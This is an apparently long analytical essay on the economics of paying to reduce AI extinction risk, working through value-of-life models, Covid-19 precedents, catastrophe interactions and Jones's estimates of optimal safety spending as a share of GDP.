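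If the danger is only three years away, removing a 1% risk is worth 37.5% of consumption a year at γ = 2. That is a far larger annual share than in the ten-year plan, but it raises about a quarter less money in total. A society with less time will pay less in total for the same reduction in risk because it has fewer years of income to pay from.

### Covid-19 as a worked precedent

Jones had made a similar calculation before he turned to AI. In the spring of 2020, Hall, Jones and Klenow estimated what share of one year's consumption Americans would give up to avoid all the deaths the pandemic might cause (*Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*). They added up the utility of everyone in the country and cut everyone's consumption by the same proportion.

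Their linear figure multiplies the rise in mortality by the value of a year of life and by the number of years that a typical victim would otherwise have lived. For mortality they used 0.81% of the population, from a projection by epidemiologists at Imperial College London that assumed no efforts to contain the virus. In that projection three-quarters of the population caught it and about 1.1% of those infected died. The value of a year was v = 6, based on the EPA's VSL. Because most victims would be old, they had only 14.5 years left on average. The result is:

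0.0081 × 6 × 14.5 = 70.5% of a year's consumption

With a curvature of 2, the answer drops to 41%. Hall and colleagues also tried a mortality rate of 0.44%, taken from early antibody testing in Indiana. That rate gives a linear figure of 38% and a corrected figure of 28%.

At γ = 2, the correction always lowers the linear figure by a percentage equal to the corrected share. A corrected share of 41% is 41% lower than the linear figure, and a corrected share of 28% is 28% lower. Curvature therefore has little effect when the corrected share is small, such as 5%.

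Other economists were publishing linear estimates at the time. Greenstone and Nigam valued the lives that social distancing might save at $7.9 trillion. Hall and colleagues assumed a million more deaths but arrived at a lower figure, $6.1 trillion. They attribute more than the entire difference to diminishing marginal utility. Zingales reached $65 trillion by assuming 7.2 million deaths and 50 lost years for each. That is more than four times what Americans consumed in a year, so it can't be what they would have paid, even if his assumptions about the virus were right.

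In his paper on AI, Jones cites the 28% as a share of GDP. In the original calculation it is a share of consumption, so the same sum is closer to 18% of GDP.

The Covid-19 figures also can't be applied to AI, even at the same mortality rate, because extinction would kill the young along with the old. A typical victim would lose about 40 years of life instead of 14.5. With v = 6, a 0.44% risk of losing 40 years has a linear value of 106% of a year's consumption, nearly three times the linear figure for the pandemic. The corrected value is 51%, not quite twice the corrected pandemic figure, because people's ability to pay does not rise in proportion to the years at stake.

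Hall and colleagues assume that a large one-year payment comes entirely out of consumption, but a country could also cut investment, for example by putting off new factories and houses. People would then be less badly off in the first year but poorer in later years. Hall and colleagues expect that allowing for this would put the answer somewhere between the linear figure and the corrected one.

### Would people really pay this much?

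A willingness to give up most of a year's consumption for a 1% reduction in risk doesn't seem to depend on an unusual choice of utility function, because Hammitt (2020), in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19*, gets similar numbers with a different method. He starts with evidence on how the VSL changes with wealth, which economists describe with an elasticity. If the elasticity is 1, a person with 10% less money has a VSL about 10% lower.

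Hammitt's method divides a risk reduction into small steps and calculates what a person would pay for each. She pays the full VSL rate for the first step. That leaves her with less money, so she pays a slightly lower rate for the next, and the rate keeps falling until the whole risk is gone. Each step also makes her more likely to survive and need the money she spent, which lowers the rate slightly further. Hammitt considers someone with $60,000 and a VSL of $10 million who could remove a 1% chance of dying this year. The linear estimate is 1% of $10 million, or $100,000.

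| Elasticity of the VSL with respect to wealth | Willingness to pay | Share of her $60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $48,600 | 81% |
| 3 | $31,100 | 52% |
| 10 | $15,900 | 27% |

Most studies put the elasticity at about 1 or lower. Hammitt describes 3 as the high end of existing estimates and 10 as far above them. The best-supported answer is therefore 81%, almost the same as the result from logarithmic utility for a single year's payment.

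Hammitt himself finds it implausible that a household earning $60,000 would pay $48,600 for safety. American households with incomes around that level spend about $54,000 a year, including $18,600 on housing, $9,400 on transport and $7,200 on food. They would have to give up most of that spending to make the payment. He suggests that people may keep a separate mental budget for health and safety. Someone who limits that budget to 20% of her income, however large the risk, might still make the ten-year payment of 15.3% a year for a 1% risk from AI, but she would refuse to pay 64% in a single year.

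He also takes seriously the possibility that the model is right and people would exhaust their resources to survive. One study he cites attributes more than 60% of American personal bankruptcies to medical spending. In a survey by Shrime and colleagues, people imagined having a fatal disease and chose between treatments with different chances of cure and of bankruptcy. On average, they valued a higher chance of cure five times as much as an equal rise in the chance of avoiding bankruptcy. This evidence comes from people who are ill or imagining that they are, so it may be a poor guide to what healthy people would pay to remove a 1% risk they can't see.

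Martin and Pindyck remark that people might pay much more than the VSL to avoid certain death, but a study they cite by Hugonnier and colleagues finds the reverse. Using data on the health spending and insurance of about 8,000 Americans, it estimates a VSL of $8.4 million and a willingness to pay of only $447,000 to avoid certain death. The formula at γ = 2 and v = 6 implies about $1.9 million over 40 years. The comparison is rough because the two estimates use different models of what people can draw on, but it suggests that even the corrected formula may overstate willingness to pay for very large risks. It doesn't cast doubt on the results for small risks paid off slowly, since these barely differ from the VSL that economists have measured.

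### Why the answers for different catastrophes do not add up

AI is one of several dangers that a government might want to remove. People who would give up 20% of their consumption to be safe from AI, and 20% to be safe from pandemics, would not necessarily give up 40% to be safe from both. Paying to remove one danger would leave them poorer, so a second payment of the same size would be a greater sacrifice. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) is the standard account of this problem.

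The paper's simplest example has two periods, now and later, and two catastrophes that are certain to strike in the later period. Each would halve consumption, so together they would leave people with a quarter of their current consumption. To prevent a catastrophe, people must give up a share of their consumption in both periods. The curvature is 2, and there is no discounting.

In this example, people would pay 40% of their consumption to prevent either catastrophe while the other still threatened. They would pay 60% to prevent both, less than the sum of the two separate amounts, 80%. If only one catastrophe existed, they would pay 33% to prevent it. They would pay more when a second one threatens because the second would leave them poor, and poor people suffer more from a further loss.

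Suppose now that preventing each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Each project is worth 40%, so both pass when judged separately, but people do best by carrying out only one. Welfare, which is negative in this utility function, is −5 if they do nothing, −4.62 if they prevent one catastrophe and −4.73 if they prevent both. Once they have prevented one, preventing the other is worth only 33% of their remaining consumption, less than the 35% it costs.

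Martin and Pindyck apply the same reasoning to rough figures for seven dangers, including a deadly virus, nuclear terrorism, a climate catastrophe and earthquakes, but not AI. With a curvature of 2, the amounts people would pay to eliminate each danger separately add up to 46% of consumption, but they would pay only 34% to eliminate all seven together. With a curvature of 4, the figures are 91% and 44%. Each of the seven projects is worth more than its estimated cost when considered alone, but the best plan at a curvature of 2 leaves out climate and earthquakes, and the best plan at 4 includes climate but leaves out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes.

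Many small projects can also cause the problem. If each is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%, a society with a utility curvature of 2 should carry out 17 and then stop, and one with a curvature of 4 should stop after six. With logarithmic utility, the ordinary rule of doing every project worth more than it costs still works, provided that each project costs a fixed share of whatever consumption remains.

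When γ = 2, the formula for a lifetime payment sets λ/(1−λ) equal to the linear figure δv, which can be added across risks. An analyst combining several risks should therefore add the linear figures and then correct the total once. For example, with v = 6, removing a 5% risk of death from AI is worth 23% of consumption, and so is removing a separate 5% risk from engineered pandemics. Removing both eliminates a total risk of just under 10%, which is worth about 37% of consumption, not the 46% obtained by adding the two separate values.

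The same logic applies to partial reductions, which are all that most AI safety work can achieve. At γ = 2, removing a 10% risk entirely is worth 37.5% of consumption, and halving it is worth 24%, which is well over half as much. Martin and Pindyck prove a general version of this result for catastrophes that reduce consumption. Valuing a programme that removes half the risk at half the willingness to pay for complete safety therefore understates its worth.

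Martin and Pindyck later extended their model to catastrophes that kill people but leave the survivors' consumption unchanged. They assume a VSL of seven times lifetime consumption and a curvature of 2. Under these assumptions, the death of 5% of the population, roughly the toll they give for the 1918 influenza pandemic, is as bad as a 26% fall in everyone's consumption. The arithmetic matches the formula for γ = 2, with 7 in place of v. The linear figure would be 35%.

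The extension also gives a tighter upper limit on what people would pay to prevent two catastrophes. The total must be less than the first share of consumption plus the second share taken from what remains. If people would pay 40% of consumption to prevent either catastrophe alone, they would pay less than 64% to prevent both. In the more cautious scenario, people would permanently pay around 10% of consumption to be free of pandemics, and about 40% of that amount is due to the risk of economic slumps. An estimate for AI that assumes an otherwise steady economy may therefore be somewhat too low.

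How much this matters for AI depends on how much the protection costs. If a government had already removed all seven dangers in the 2015 paper, the benefit of one more project, measured in utility, would have to exceed its cost by about half to be worthwhile, at a curvature of 2. A project worth 15% of consumption would easily pass this test if it cost 1%, but would fail if it cost 12%. Competition from other dangers is therefore a weak objection to spending 1% of GDP on AI safety, but a serious one to spending 10% or more. The rule is exact only for catastrophes that reduce consumption, and Martin and Pindyck note that it fails for those that kill.

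### Willingness to pay and the compensation people would demand

The same model gives the compensation that people would demand to bear a risk, which their income does not limit. Suppose that someone offers a person a permanent rise in consumption, equal to a share κ of its present level, if she accepts a one-off risk of death. The smallest rise she would take solves:

(1−δ)u((1+κ)c) = u(c)

These figures for v = 6 show how far it departs from her willingness to pay as the risk grows.

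| Risk | Would pay to remove it, γ = 1 | Would demand to accept it, γ = 1 | Would pay to remove it, γ = 2 | Would demand to accept it, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.8% | 6.2% | 5.7% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 26% | 37% | 23% | 46% |
| 10% | 45% | 95% | 37.5% | 200% |
| 50% | 95% | About 40,000% | 75% | No amount is enough |

At γ = 2, no increase in consumption can compensate her for a risk above one in seven. A year of life now gives her 6 units of utility, and unlimited consumption would raise that to 7 at most. A six-in-seven chance of 7 units is worth the same as 6 units for certain, so she would refuse any offer with worse odds. This limit exists only when γ is above 1. At γ = 0.5, she would accept even a 50% risk in return for sixteen times her present consumption.

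The gap is even wider when the period is short. With a remaining life worth 180 years of consumption and γ = 2, she would pay 64% of one year's consumption to remove a 1% risk. But no increase in a single year's consumption would compensate her for accepting that risk, because even unlimited consumption would add at most 1 unit of utility that year, while the risk lowers her expected utility by 1.8 units. If she could save the money and spread it over 40 years, about $107,000 would be enough.

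Hammitt's formula also applies to increases in risk, and it gives the same asymmetry without assuming a particular utility function for consumption. With an elasticity of 1, the person who would pay $48,600 to remove a 1% risk would demand about $260,000 to accept a further 1%, while no amount of money would be enough if the elasticity were 3.

The appropriate measure depends on who has the right to decide whether the risk exists. If people will face the danger anyway and a government asks them to fund protection, the relevant amount is what they would pay. Jones frames his 2025 estimate this way because he assumes that AI development will go ahead. If a company needed the public's consent before creating the danger, the relevant amount would be what people would demand in compensation. The two amounts hardly differ for a 1% risk spread over a lifetime, but for a 10% risk at γ = 2, people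 would pay 37.5% of consumption to avoid it and demand 200% to accept it. A low willingness to pay therefore does not show that people would consent to the risk, because it may reflect only their limited income.

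## Adding the future that extinction would destroy

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from the choices of workers and drivers who expected ordinary incomes and lifespans. AI might raise both by speeding up economic growth and producing cures. Extinction would also prevent the births of future generations, who don't appear in wage data. Higher incomes, longer lives and future generations all increase the value of what extinction would destroy. How much they increase willingness to pay depends on the curvature of utility, the discount rate and, for growth, when people pay.

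### Faster growth

Suppose a planner acts for a society that could last indefinitely. Consumption per person starts at 1 and grows at a rate g. The planner discounts future wellbeing at a rate ρ, so wellbeing t years from now counts e^(−ρt) times as much as wellbeing today. The counterpart of v is then V, the average utility of all future years, weighted by these discount factors:

V = ρ ∫ e^(−ρt) u(e^(gt)) dt

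Without growth, V equals v (at γ = 1 or 2, the two cases used here). With logarithmic utility, growth adds the same amount of utility every year, so utility in year t is v + gt. The weighted average of t is 1/ρ. At γ = 2, utility in year t is v + 1 − e^(−gt), and the weighted average of e^(−gt) is ρ/(ρ+g). The results are:

V = v + g/ρ when γ = 1

V = v + g/(ρ+g) when γ = 2

*The Economics of p(doom)* uses a 3% discount rate and 30% growth in its baseline. The growth rate is based on the view that a fully automated economy would grow about as fast as computing power has accumulated. With v = 6, logarithmic utility gives V = 6 + 10 = 16. At γ = 2, utility can never rise above 7, so growth adds only 0.9 and V is 6.9.

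Now let the planner remove an immediate extinction risk δ by giving up a share λ of consumption in every future year. With logarithmic utility, this lowers utility by −log(1−λ) each year, however rich people have become. Setting that loss equal to δV gives:

λ = 1 − exp(−δV)

The planner would pay 15% of consumption to remove a 1% risk and 80% to remove a 10% risk, compared with 5.8% and 45% without growth.

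At γ = 2, the loss of utility in year t is e^(−gt) × λ/(1−λ), which shrinks as people get richer. Its weighted average is ρ/(ρ+g) times λ/(1−λ), so the equation becomes:

λ/(1−λ) = δV(ρ+g)/ρ

With these numbers, (ρ+g)/ρ is 11, and 11 times 6.9 is 76. For a 1% risk, λ/(1−λ) is therefore 0.76, so willingness to pay is 43% of consumption. For a 10% risk, the ratio is 7.6 and willingness to pay is 88%. Growth has hardly changed the value of the future, yet willingness to pay to avoid a 1% risk has risen from 5.7% to 43% of consumption.

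This is because later payments barely reduce the planner's utility. After ten years of 30% growth, people consume 20 times as much as today. Giving up 43% of their consumption then reduces utility by only a twentieth as much as it would now, although it raises 20 times as much money. About 96% of the total utility loss falls in the first ten years.

AI safety needs money before the danger arrives, and probably before the boom. Suppose instead that consumption stays at today's level for ten years while people pay, and that the risk and the growth both arrive at the end. The planner discounts everything at 3%, so the ten years of payments count as 8.6 years and the future counts for 74% of its value. At γ = 2, that future is worth 6.9/0.03, or 230 years of today's consumption. The share of consumption s that people would pay each year solves s/(1−s) = 0.01 × 0.74 × 230/8.6, which gives 16.5%.

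| Payment to remove a 1% risk | γ = 1, no growth | γ = 1, 30% growth | γ = 2, no growth | γ = 2, 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all future consumption | 5.8% | 15% | 5.7% | 43% |
| Share of consumption for ten years before growth begins | 16% | 37% | 14.6% | 16.5% |

A share of today's income and a share of all future income therefore measure different things, and curvature affects them in opposite ways. The 43% figure is a share of all future consumption. On the same assumptions, people would pay 16.5% a year out of incomes like today's. The lower row is the relevant one for decisions about spending now.

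Jones's 2025 paper keeps the value of a life at $10 million, though he notes that growth from AI would make the true figure larger. At his curvature of 2, and with v = 4.5, even unlimited consumption would raise the value by only 22%.

The share of all future consumption is sensitive to both growth and discounting. For a 1% risk and v = 6:

| Growth | Discount rate | V at γ = 1 | Share paid at γ = 1 | V at γ = 2 | Share paid at γ = 2 |
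|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 6.7 | 6.4% | 6.4 | 9.6% |
| 10% | 3% | 9.3 | 8.9% | 6.8 | 23% |
| 30% | 3% | 16 | 15% | 6.9 | 43% |
| 30% | 1% | 36 | 30% | 7.0 | 68% |

The 2% row may count some growth twice. Workers who expect their wages to rise already consider that when they decide what risks to take, so the VSL probably includes ordinary growth.

The results do not depend much on the planner's infinite horizon. A person with 40 years left, who discounts by 1% a year and expects 30% growth, would give up 11% of her consumption for life at γ = 1 and 41% at γ = 2. These figures apply only to safety measures that leave the growth in place, unlike a ban on AI, which would remove the growth along with the risk.

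### Longer lives

At γ = 2, the utility of a year of life has an upper limit, so even unlimited consumption raises it by at most a sixth when v = 6. Extra years of life aren't subject to this limit, and a second lifetime doubles total utility if it isn't discounted. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones describes lower mortality as being "in the same units" as extinction risk, because both change the chance of being alive.

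In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) considers a much larger gain than Jones does. He supposes that advanced AI could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. People alive today would then live another 1,400 years on average instead of 40.

The effect on willingness to pay depends on discounting. A remaining life of 40 years can be modeled as a constant 2.5% chance of death each year, and one of 1,400 years as a 0.07% chance. The longer life is worth 35 times as much with no discounting, but only 1.8 times as much at a 3% discount rate, because most of the added years are centuries away. The next table applies such ratios to Jones's value of 180 years of consumption for a remaining life. It shows what people would pay each year for ten years, at γ = 2, to remove a 1% risk.

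| Prospect if AI goes well | Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | Yearly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Today's lifespans | 180 | 15% |
| Mortality falls from 1% to 0.5% a year, 1% discounting | 240 | 19% |
| 1,400 more years, 3% discounting | 322 | 24% |
| 1,400 more years, no discounting | 6,300 | 86% |

These rows assume that the cures are certain if humanity survives. An analyst who gives them a 50% chance should average the values with and without them, which gives 251 with 3% discounting. The cures must also arrive within the lifetimes of the people paying. Jones allows for such benefits only through the top of his range for the value of a life, $15 million.

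Longer lives also justify taking a larger risk to build AI. In Jones's model, society can adopt an AI that raises growth from 2% to 10% but carries a one-off risk of extinction. At γ = 2, adoption is worthwhile if the risk is below 4.9%. If the AI also halves mortality, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the limit rises to 29%. At γ = 3, it rises from 1.9% to 26.5%. With Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years, AI increases life expectancy whenever the risk is below 97%, since a 3% chance of 1,400 years is an expected 42 years, slightly more than the 40 expected without AI. Discounting at 3% lowers that limit to 44%.

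These high limits are consistent with a high willingness to pay for safety. In the 3% case, a remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption without AI and 322 with it. If AI is coming anyway and carries a 10% risk of extinction, removing that risk is worth 32 years of consumption per person, compared with 18 at today's lifespans. But people who could choose between this AI and none would prefer to build it, because a 90% chance of 322 years is worth 290, well above 180. Better cures therefore raise the amount people would pay for safety research and lower the amount they would pay for a ban.

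Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day, so pausing AI development to make it safer reduces people's own chance of living to see the cures it might bring. Using his mortality figures, no discounting and an initial risk of 10%, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 2.2 percentage points. In most of the cases he models, the best delay is a few years at most, though it is longer when the initial risk is very high and safety work progresses slowly. This threshold does not apply to safety research that doesn't delay AI.

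### People not yet born

Jones includes future generations by adding their welfare to the value of the lives of people alive today. Each future life is assumed to be worth twice the average remaining life of someone alive now, because a newborn has a whole life ahead, while the average American has lived about half of hers. If N is the number of future people counted, divided by today's population, the total is (1 + 2N) times the original value. Including one generation as large as the present one therefore triples the total.

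The linear figure grows in proportion to the number of generations, so that number soon dominates the estimate. If a generation the size of today's population is born every 30 years forever, the discount rate determines how many present generations the series is equivalent to. The payments are again made for ten years, with γ = 2, to remove a 1% risk.

| Discount rate on future lives | Equivalent number of generations | Value at stake, in years of consumption | Yearly payment |
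|---|---|---|---|
| Future people not counted | 0 | 180 | 15% |
| 3% | 0.7 | 427 | 30% |
| 1% | 2.9 | 1,209 | 55% |
| 0.1% | 33 | 12,000 | 92% |

The last row illustrates why Shulman and Thornley say that following the longtermist argument would require the present generation to sacrifice more than voters would accept. Even a planner who gives all generations equal weight might use a rate like 0.1%, because humanity could die out for other reasons. If the chance of that were a constant 0.1% per year, humanity would last another 1,000 years on average.

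The discount rate in this table applies to wellbeing and is easily confused with the rate that governments apply to money. Alexandrie and Eden (2023) note in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* that someone can refuse to discount future welfare and still discount future consumption. This is because an extra dollar matters less to richer people, while being alive matters no less to them. With 2% growth, γ = 2 and a 1% rate on wellbeing, the matching rate on money is 1% + 2 × 2% = 5%. Applying 5% to a fixed value of life would reduce the total for the endless series of generations from 2.9 to 0.3. The calculation in money gives roughly the right answer only if the value of a life also rises with income, by about 4% a year in this case.

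Wage studies cannot settle the ethical dispute over whether to count unborn people. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a catastrophe that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. For people now alive, the second is only slightly worse. Parfit nevertheless held that the difference between the two catastrophes is greater than the difference between peace and the first. His reason was that only extinction prevents all later generations, and the Earth should remain habitable for at least a billion years. A calculation based on the VSL ranks these differences the other way, because it values the deaths of the last 1% the same as any others.

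On a person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone, and people who never exist lose nothing. Comparing *The A.I. Dilemma* with Bostrom's paper shows how much depends on whether one takes this view, since Bostrom does and Jones's planner does not. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* points out that extinction would still be a serious matter, because it would mean 7.6 billion premature deaths, based on the world population at the time. For someone who holds this view, N should be zero, and the earlier estimates do not change.

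Unborn people cannot pay, so a willingness to pay that includes them must measure what living people would give up for their sake, which could be much less than a moral theory recommends. An analyst who sets N from ethical argument has estimated what people ought to pay, and should label the result accordingly. Adding N to a model with an infinite-horizon planner would count future people twice, because the planner's future already includes them. When the planner counts total welfare and the population grows at a rate n, Jones replaces ρ with ρ − n. With 1% population growth, a 3% discount rate becomes 2%, and the payment under logarithmic utility for a 1% risk with 30% growth rises from 15% to 19%.

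Giving the future more weight can make a planner either more or less cautious about building AI. Jones considers an AI that would immediately make consumption infinite. At γ = 2 and with unchanged mortality, reducing his discount rate (net of births) from 1% to −0.45% cuts the acceptable extinction risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If the AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. Longer lives make the population larger in every later period, and a planner who barely discounts the future gives those additional people great weight. In both cases, the lower discount rate raises willingness to pay for safety once AI is on its way.

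Counting future people may not justify prioritising AI over other dangers either. Alexandrie and Eden examine the assumption that humanity would recover its numbers after any disaster short of extinction. They divide the percentage of lives lost in the long run by the percentage lost at once. For extinction, the ratio is 1. If a pandemic killed half the population and numbers then recovered, the ratio would be close to zero, and preventing extinction would deserve priority. But if the population remained forever at half the size it would otherwise have been, the ratio would be 1, the same as for extinction.

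Of the three population models they study, only the Malthusian one, in which natural resources limit population size, clearly predicts that the population would recover. It does not recover in a standard economic model of fertility, and is unlikely to in a model where social norms determine family size. If they are right, counting future generations multiplies the value of preventing a deadly pandemic and the value of preventing extinction by the same factor, so the case for prioritizing AI over pandemics must rest on the size of the risks and the cost of reducing them.

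### Lost consumption and lost lives

*Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* is the fullest published calculation of what a society would pay, permanently, to be free of events that kill. Martin and Pindyck avoid the intercept by replacing each death with a fall in consumption that would be equally bad. If the VSL is s times lifetime consumption, a dead person counts as someone who consumes this share of her former amount:

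ε = [1 + s(γ−1)]^(−1/(γ−1))

At the central value of s = 7, ε is 12.5% when γ = 2 and 26% when γ = 3. When γ = 2, a death is therefore equivalent to losing 88% of consumption.

They then assume that pandemics and economic slumps strike repeatedly at random. Pandemics reduce the population but don't change the survivors' consumption, while slumps reduce everyone's consumption. In the main results, γ is 3, the discount rate is 5%, consumption grows by 2% a year and population by 1%.

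| Scenario | Pandemics | Slumps | Share paid to end pandemics | Share paid to end slumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | Every 50 years, killing 4% | Every 13 years, costing 12% | 10% | 23% |
| Higher risk | Every 25 years, killing 4% | Every 3.4 years, costing 5% | 18% | 31% |

The frequencies and losses are averages. In the lower-risk scenario, the formula puts the payment to end pandemics at 9.5% with slumps and 6.3% without them, so slumps account for about a third of it (the paper gives both a third and 40%). The VSL matters more, since reducing s from 7 to 3 cuts the payment roughly in half.

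The lower-risk pandemics give each person a 0.08% chance of death per year, close to the yearly rate implied by a 1% risk of extinction from AI over ten years. But the 10% figure can't be applied directly to AI, because the pandemic risk and the payments continue for ever, whereas Jones's AI risk occurs once.

Martin and Pindyck's equations count people who were never born as deaths, although the two economists say they take no position on the value of having more or fewer people. The equations compare the actual population at each date with the one that would have existed without catastrophes, and treat everyone missing as dead. After a pandemic, this gap never closes and widens as the population grows, so it includes descendants who were never born. Part of the 10% is therefore a payment for future people, discounted at 5% a year.

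Their method also gives misleading results for an economy that AI has transformed. It keeps the VSL at seven times lifetime consumption however rich people become, so at γ = 3, the utility lost in a death falls to a quarter when consumption doubles. In the function with an intercept, a richer life is always worth at least as much as a poorer one. The difference is modest at 2% growth, but at 30% growth their formula reduces the payment to end the same pandemics from about 10% of consumption to less than 1%.

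## From willingness to pay to worthwhile spending

People might be willing to give up 11% of their consumption for ten years to remove a 1% risk of extinction, but how much they should spend also depends on how much risk a given sum removes. Jones's 2025 paper is the main published attempt to account for this in the case of AI.

The figures below come from Jones's March 2025 working paper. Jones reported the same main results, 15.8% and 8.3% of GDP, in a January 2025 draft. The paper became chapter 16 of *The Economics of Transformative AI*, edited by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2026). Jones keeps the same main conclusion in the abstract of the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025).

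### The choice between consumption and safety

Jones divides the future into two parts. The first is a period of T years, during which people divide their income y between consumption c and mitigation spending x. The danger comes once, at the end of that period. With probability δ(x) everyone dies, and otherwise people live out the rest of their lives and spend nothing more on safety. They choose x to make this sum as large as possible:

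u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

V is the total utility of the years after the danger has passed, and β discounts it to the present. Income doesn't depend on x, so spending on safety neither slows AI nor reduces the growth it brings. A lower β could account for other threats to survival, such as nuclear war, which make people less likely to enjoy those later years.

The best level of spending satisfies the first-order condition:

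u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is the utility people lose by giving up one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the utility they gain, which equals the resulting fall in risk multiplied by the value of surviving. Suppose survival is worth $6.8 million to each person. Spending another $1,000 per person is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk by 2 in 10,000, a gain worth $1,360, but not if it lowers the risk by only 1 in 10,000, a gain worth $680.

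Jones also writes the condition in terms of s, the share of income spent on safety:

s/(1−s) = η × δ × (value of remaining life in years of consumption)

Here η is the elasticity of the risk, the percentage by which it falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests that η is plausibly at least 0.01, so that 1% more spending would lower a 1% risk to 0.9999%. Multiplying 0.01 by a 1% risk and by 180 years gives 1.8% of GDP. This quick calculation shows why the best amount to spend might exceed 1% of GDP, but the elasticity is a guess and changes with the amount already spent. To find that best amount, Jones needs a formula for the risk at every level of spending.

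### How spending lowers the risk

The formula is:

δ(x) = (1−φ)δ0 + φδ0 × exp(−αNx)

With no spending, the risk is δ0. Spending can remove at most a fraction φ of it. The removable part shrinks exponentially as spending rises, so each further dollar removes less risk than the one before. The risk depends on the combined budget Nx, where N is the number of people and x is what each of them spends. One person's dollar does almost nothing, but if everyone contributes a dollar, everyone benefits from the whole sum. The model therefore describes a collective decision, such as a national budget, rather than individual purchases.

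The parameter α sets how quickly the removable risk falls as spending rises. Jones derives it from a more intuitive quantity, ξ, the share of the removable risk that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate. He uses the formula αN = −T × ln(1−ξ), which gives 6.93 at the baseline. The table lists all the inputs and the ranges he uses in simulations.

| Input | Baseline | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|
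| Extinction risk without mitigation spending (δ0) | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share of the risk that spending could remove (φ) | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate (ξ) | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| Years until the danger (T) | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| Curvature (γ) | 2 | Fixed |
| Discount rate | 1% a year | Fixed |
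| Weight on future generations | 0 | Fixed |

In slides from August 2025, Jones states the effectiveness assumption more plainly, saying that spending a year's US GDP reduces the risk from 1% to 0.75%. This assumption doesn't look optimistic, since all that spending would remove only a quarter of the risk.

### The baseline result and its variations

With the danger ten years away, the value of remaining life is about 122 years of consumption instead of 180. At γ = 2, the first-order condition then becomes:

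exp(6.93s) = 6.93 × 0.005 × 122 × (1−s)²

The 0.005 is the removable half of the 1% risk. At s = 0.158, both sides equal about 3.0. The best choice is therefore to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which eliminates two-thirds of the removable risk and leaves a total risk of 0.67%.

Jones then changes one input at a time.

| Case | Share of GDP spent each year | Risk remaining |
|---|---|---|
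| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| 80% of the risk is removable | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Danger in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Danger in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
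| One future generation counted | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The best level of spending stays above 5% of GDP in every case, including those that value a life at $5 million or $15 million. More effective spending can justify a smaller budget. If spending a year's GDP would eliminate 80% of the removable risk instead of 50%, the best share falls from 15.8% to 12.5%, because people reach a low risk sooner and have less reason to keep spending.

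The last row counts one future generation, which Jones describes as tripling the value at stake. An exact tripling would give 27.4%. The published 29.5% follows if the ten-year delay reduces the value of the lives of people alive now but not of those yet to be born.

The elasticity η is much higher in the full model than in the quick calculation. It is 0.275 at the baseline and at least 0.058 in all these cases, compared with the 0.01 that Jones proposed as a plausible minimum. The two methods therefore support each other less than their similar conclusions suggest.

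Jones also gives an approximation that shows which inputs matter:

s ≈ WTP − 1/(ξT)

At the baseline, willingness to pay (WTP) to eliminate the removable risk is 0.5% of 120 years, or 60% of a year's GDP. Subtracting the second term, 1/(0.5 × 10), or 20%, gives worthwhile spending of 40%. This is far above the exact 15.8% because the approximation ignores that giving up consumption becomes harder as more is given up. At an initial risk of 0.5%, the approximation gives 10%, which is closer to the exact 8.3%.

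When the second term exceeds the first, people should spend nothing. In the exact model, zero spending is best if even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones writes this condition as ξ × T × WTP < 1. At the baseline, the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so some spending is worthwhile. If only a tenth of the risk were removable (ξ = 0.1), the left side would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero. The best budget would also be zero if the initial risk were 0.1%.

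### The simulations

Because all these inputs are uncertain, Jones drew 10 million random combinations from the ranges in the table of inputs, treating every value within a range as equally likely. He calculated the best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk for each combination. He then repeated the exercise counting one future generation, and again with initial risks of up to 10%.

| Result | Present generation only, risk up to 2% | One future generation, risk up to 2% | Present generation only, risk up to 10% |
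|---|---|---|---|
| Mean share of GDP | 8.1% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Runs with zero spending | 33.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% |
| Runs with at least 1% of GDP | 65.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |

The claim that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most cases is based on the 65.1%. That figure is the share of the combinations Jones chose to consider in which such spending is justified, not the probability that it is right, and it changes when he changes the ranges. Raising the maximum risk from 2% to 10% more than doubles the mean.

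The best level of safety spending is above zero but below 1% of GDP in fewer than 2% of the main runs. In the two-thirds of runs with some spending, the average is about 12% of GDP. Once any spending is worthwhile in this model, a large budget soon becomes worthwhile too, so the result depends heavily on whether a case meets the condition for zero spending.

### Checking the units

Jones's baseline result conflicts with the limits on willingness to pay. With the same value of life, curvature and delay, people would give up at most about 11% of their consumption a year for ten years to remove a 1% risk entirely, and at most 3.9% a year to remove a third of it. Yet in the baseline they spend 15.8% a year to remove that third. Worthwhile spending can't exceed willingness to pay, so something in the calculation must be inconsistent.

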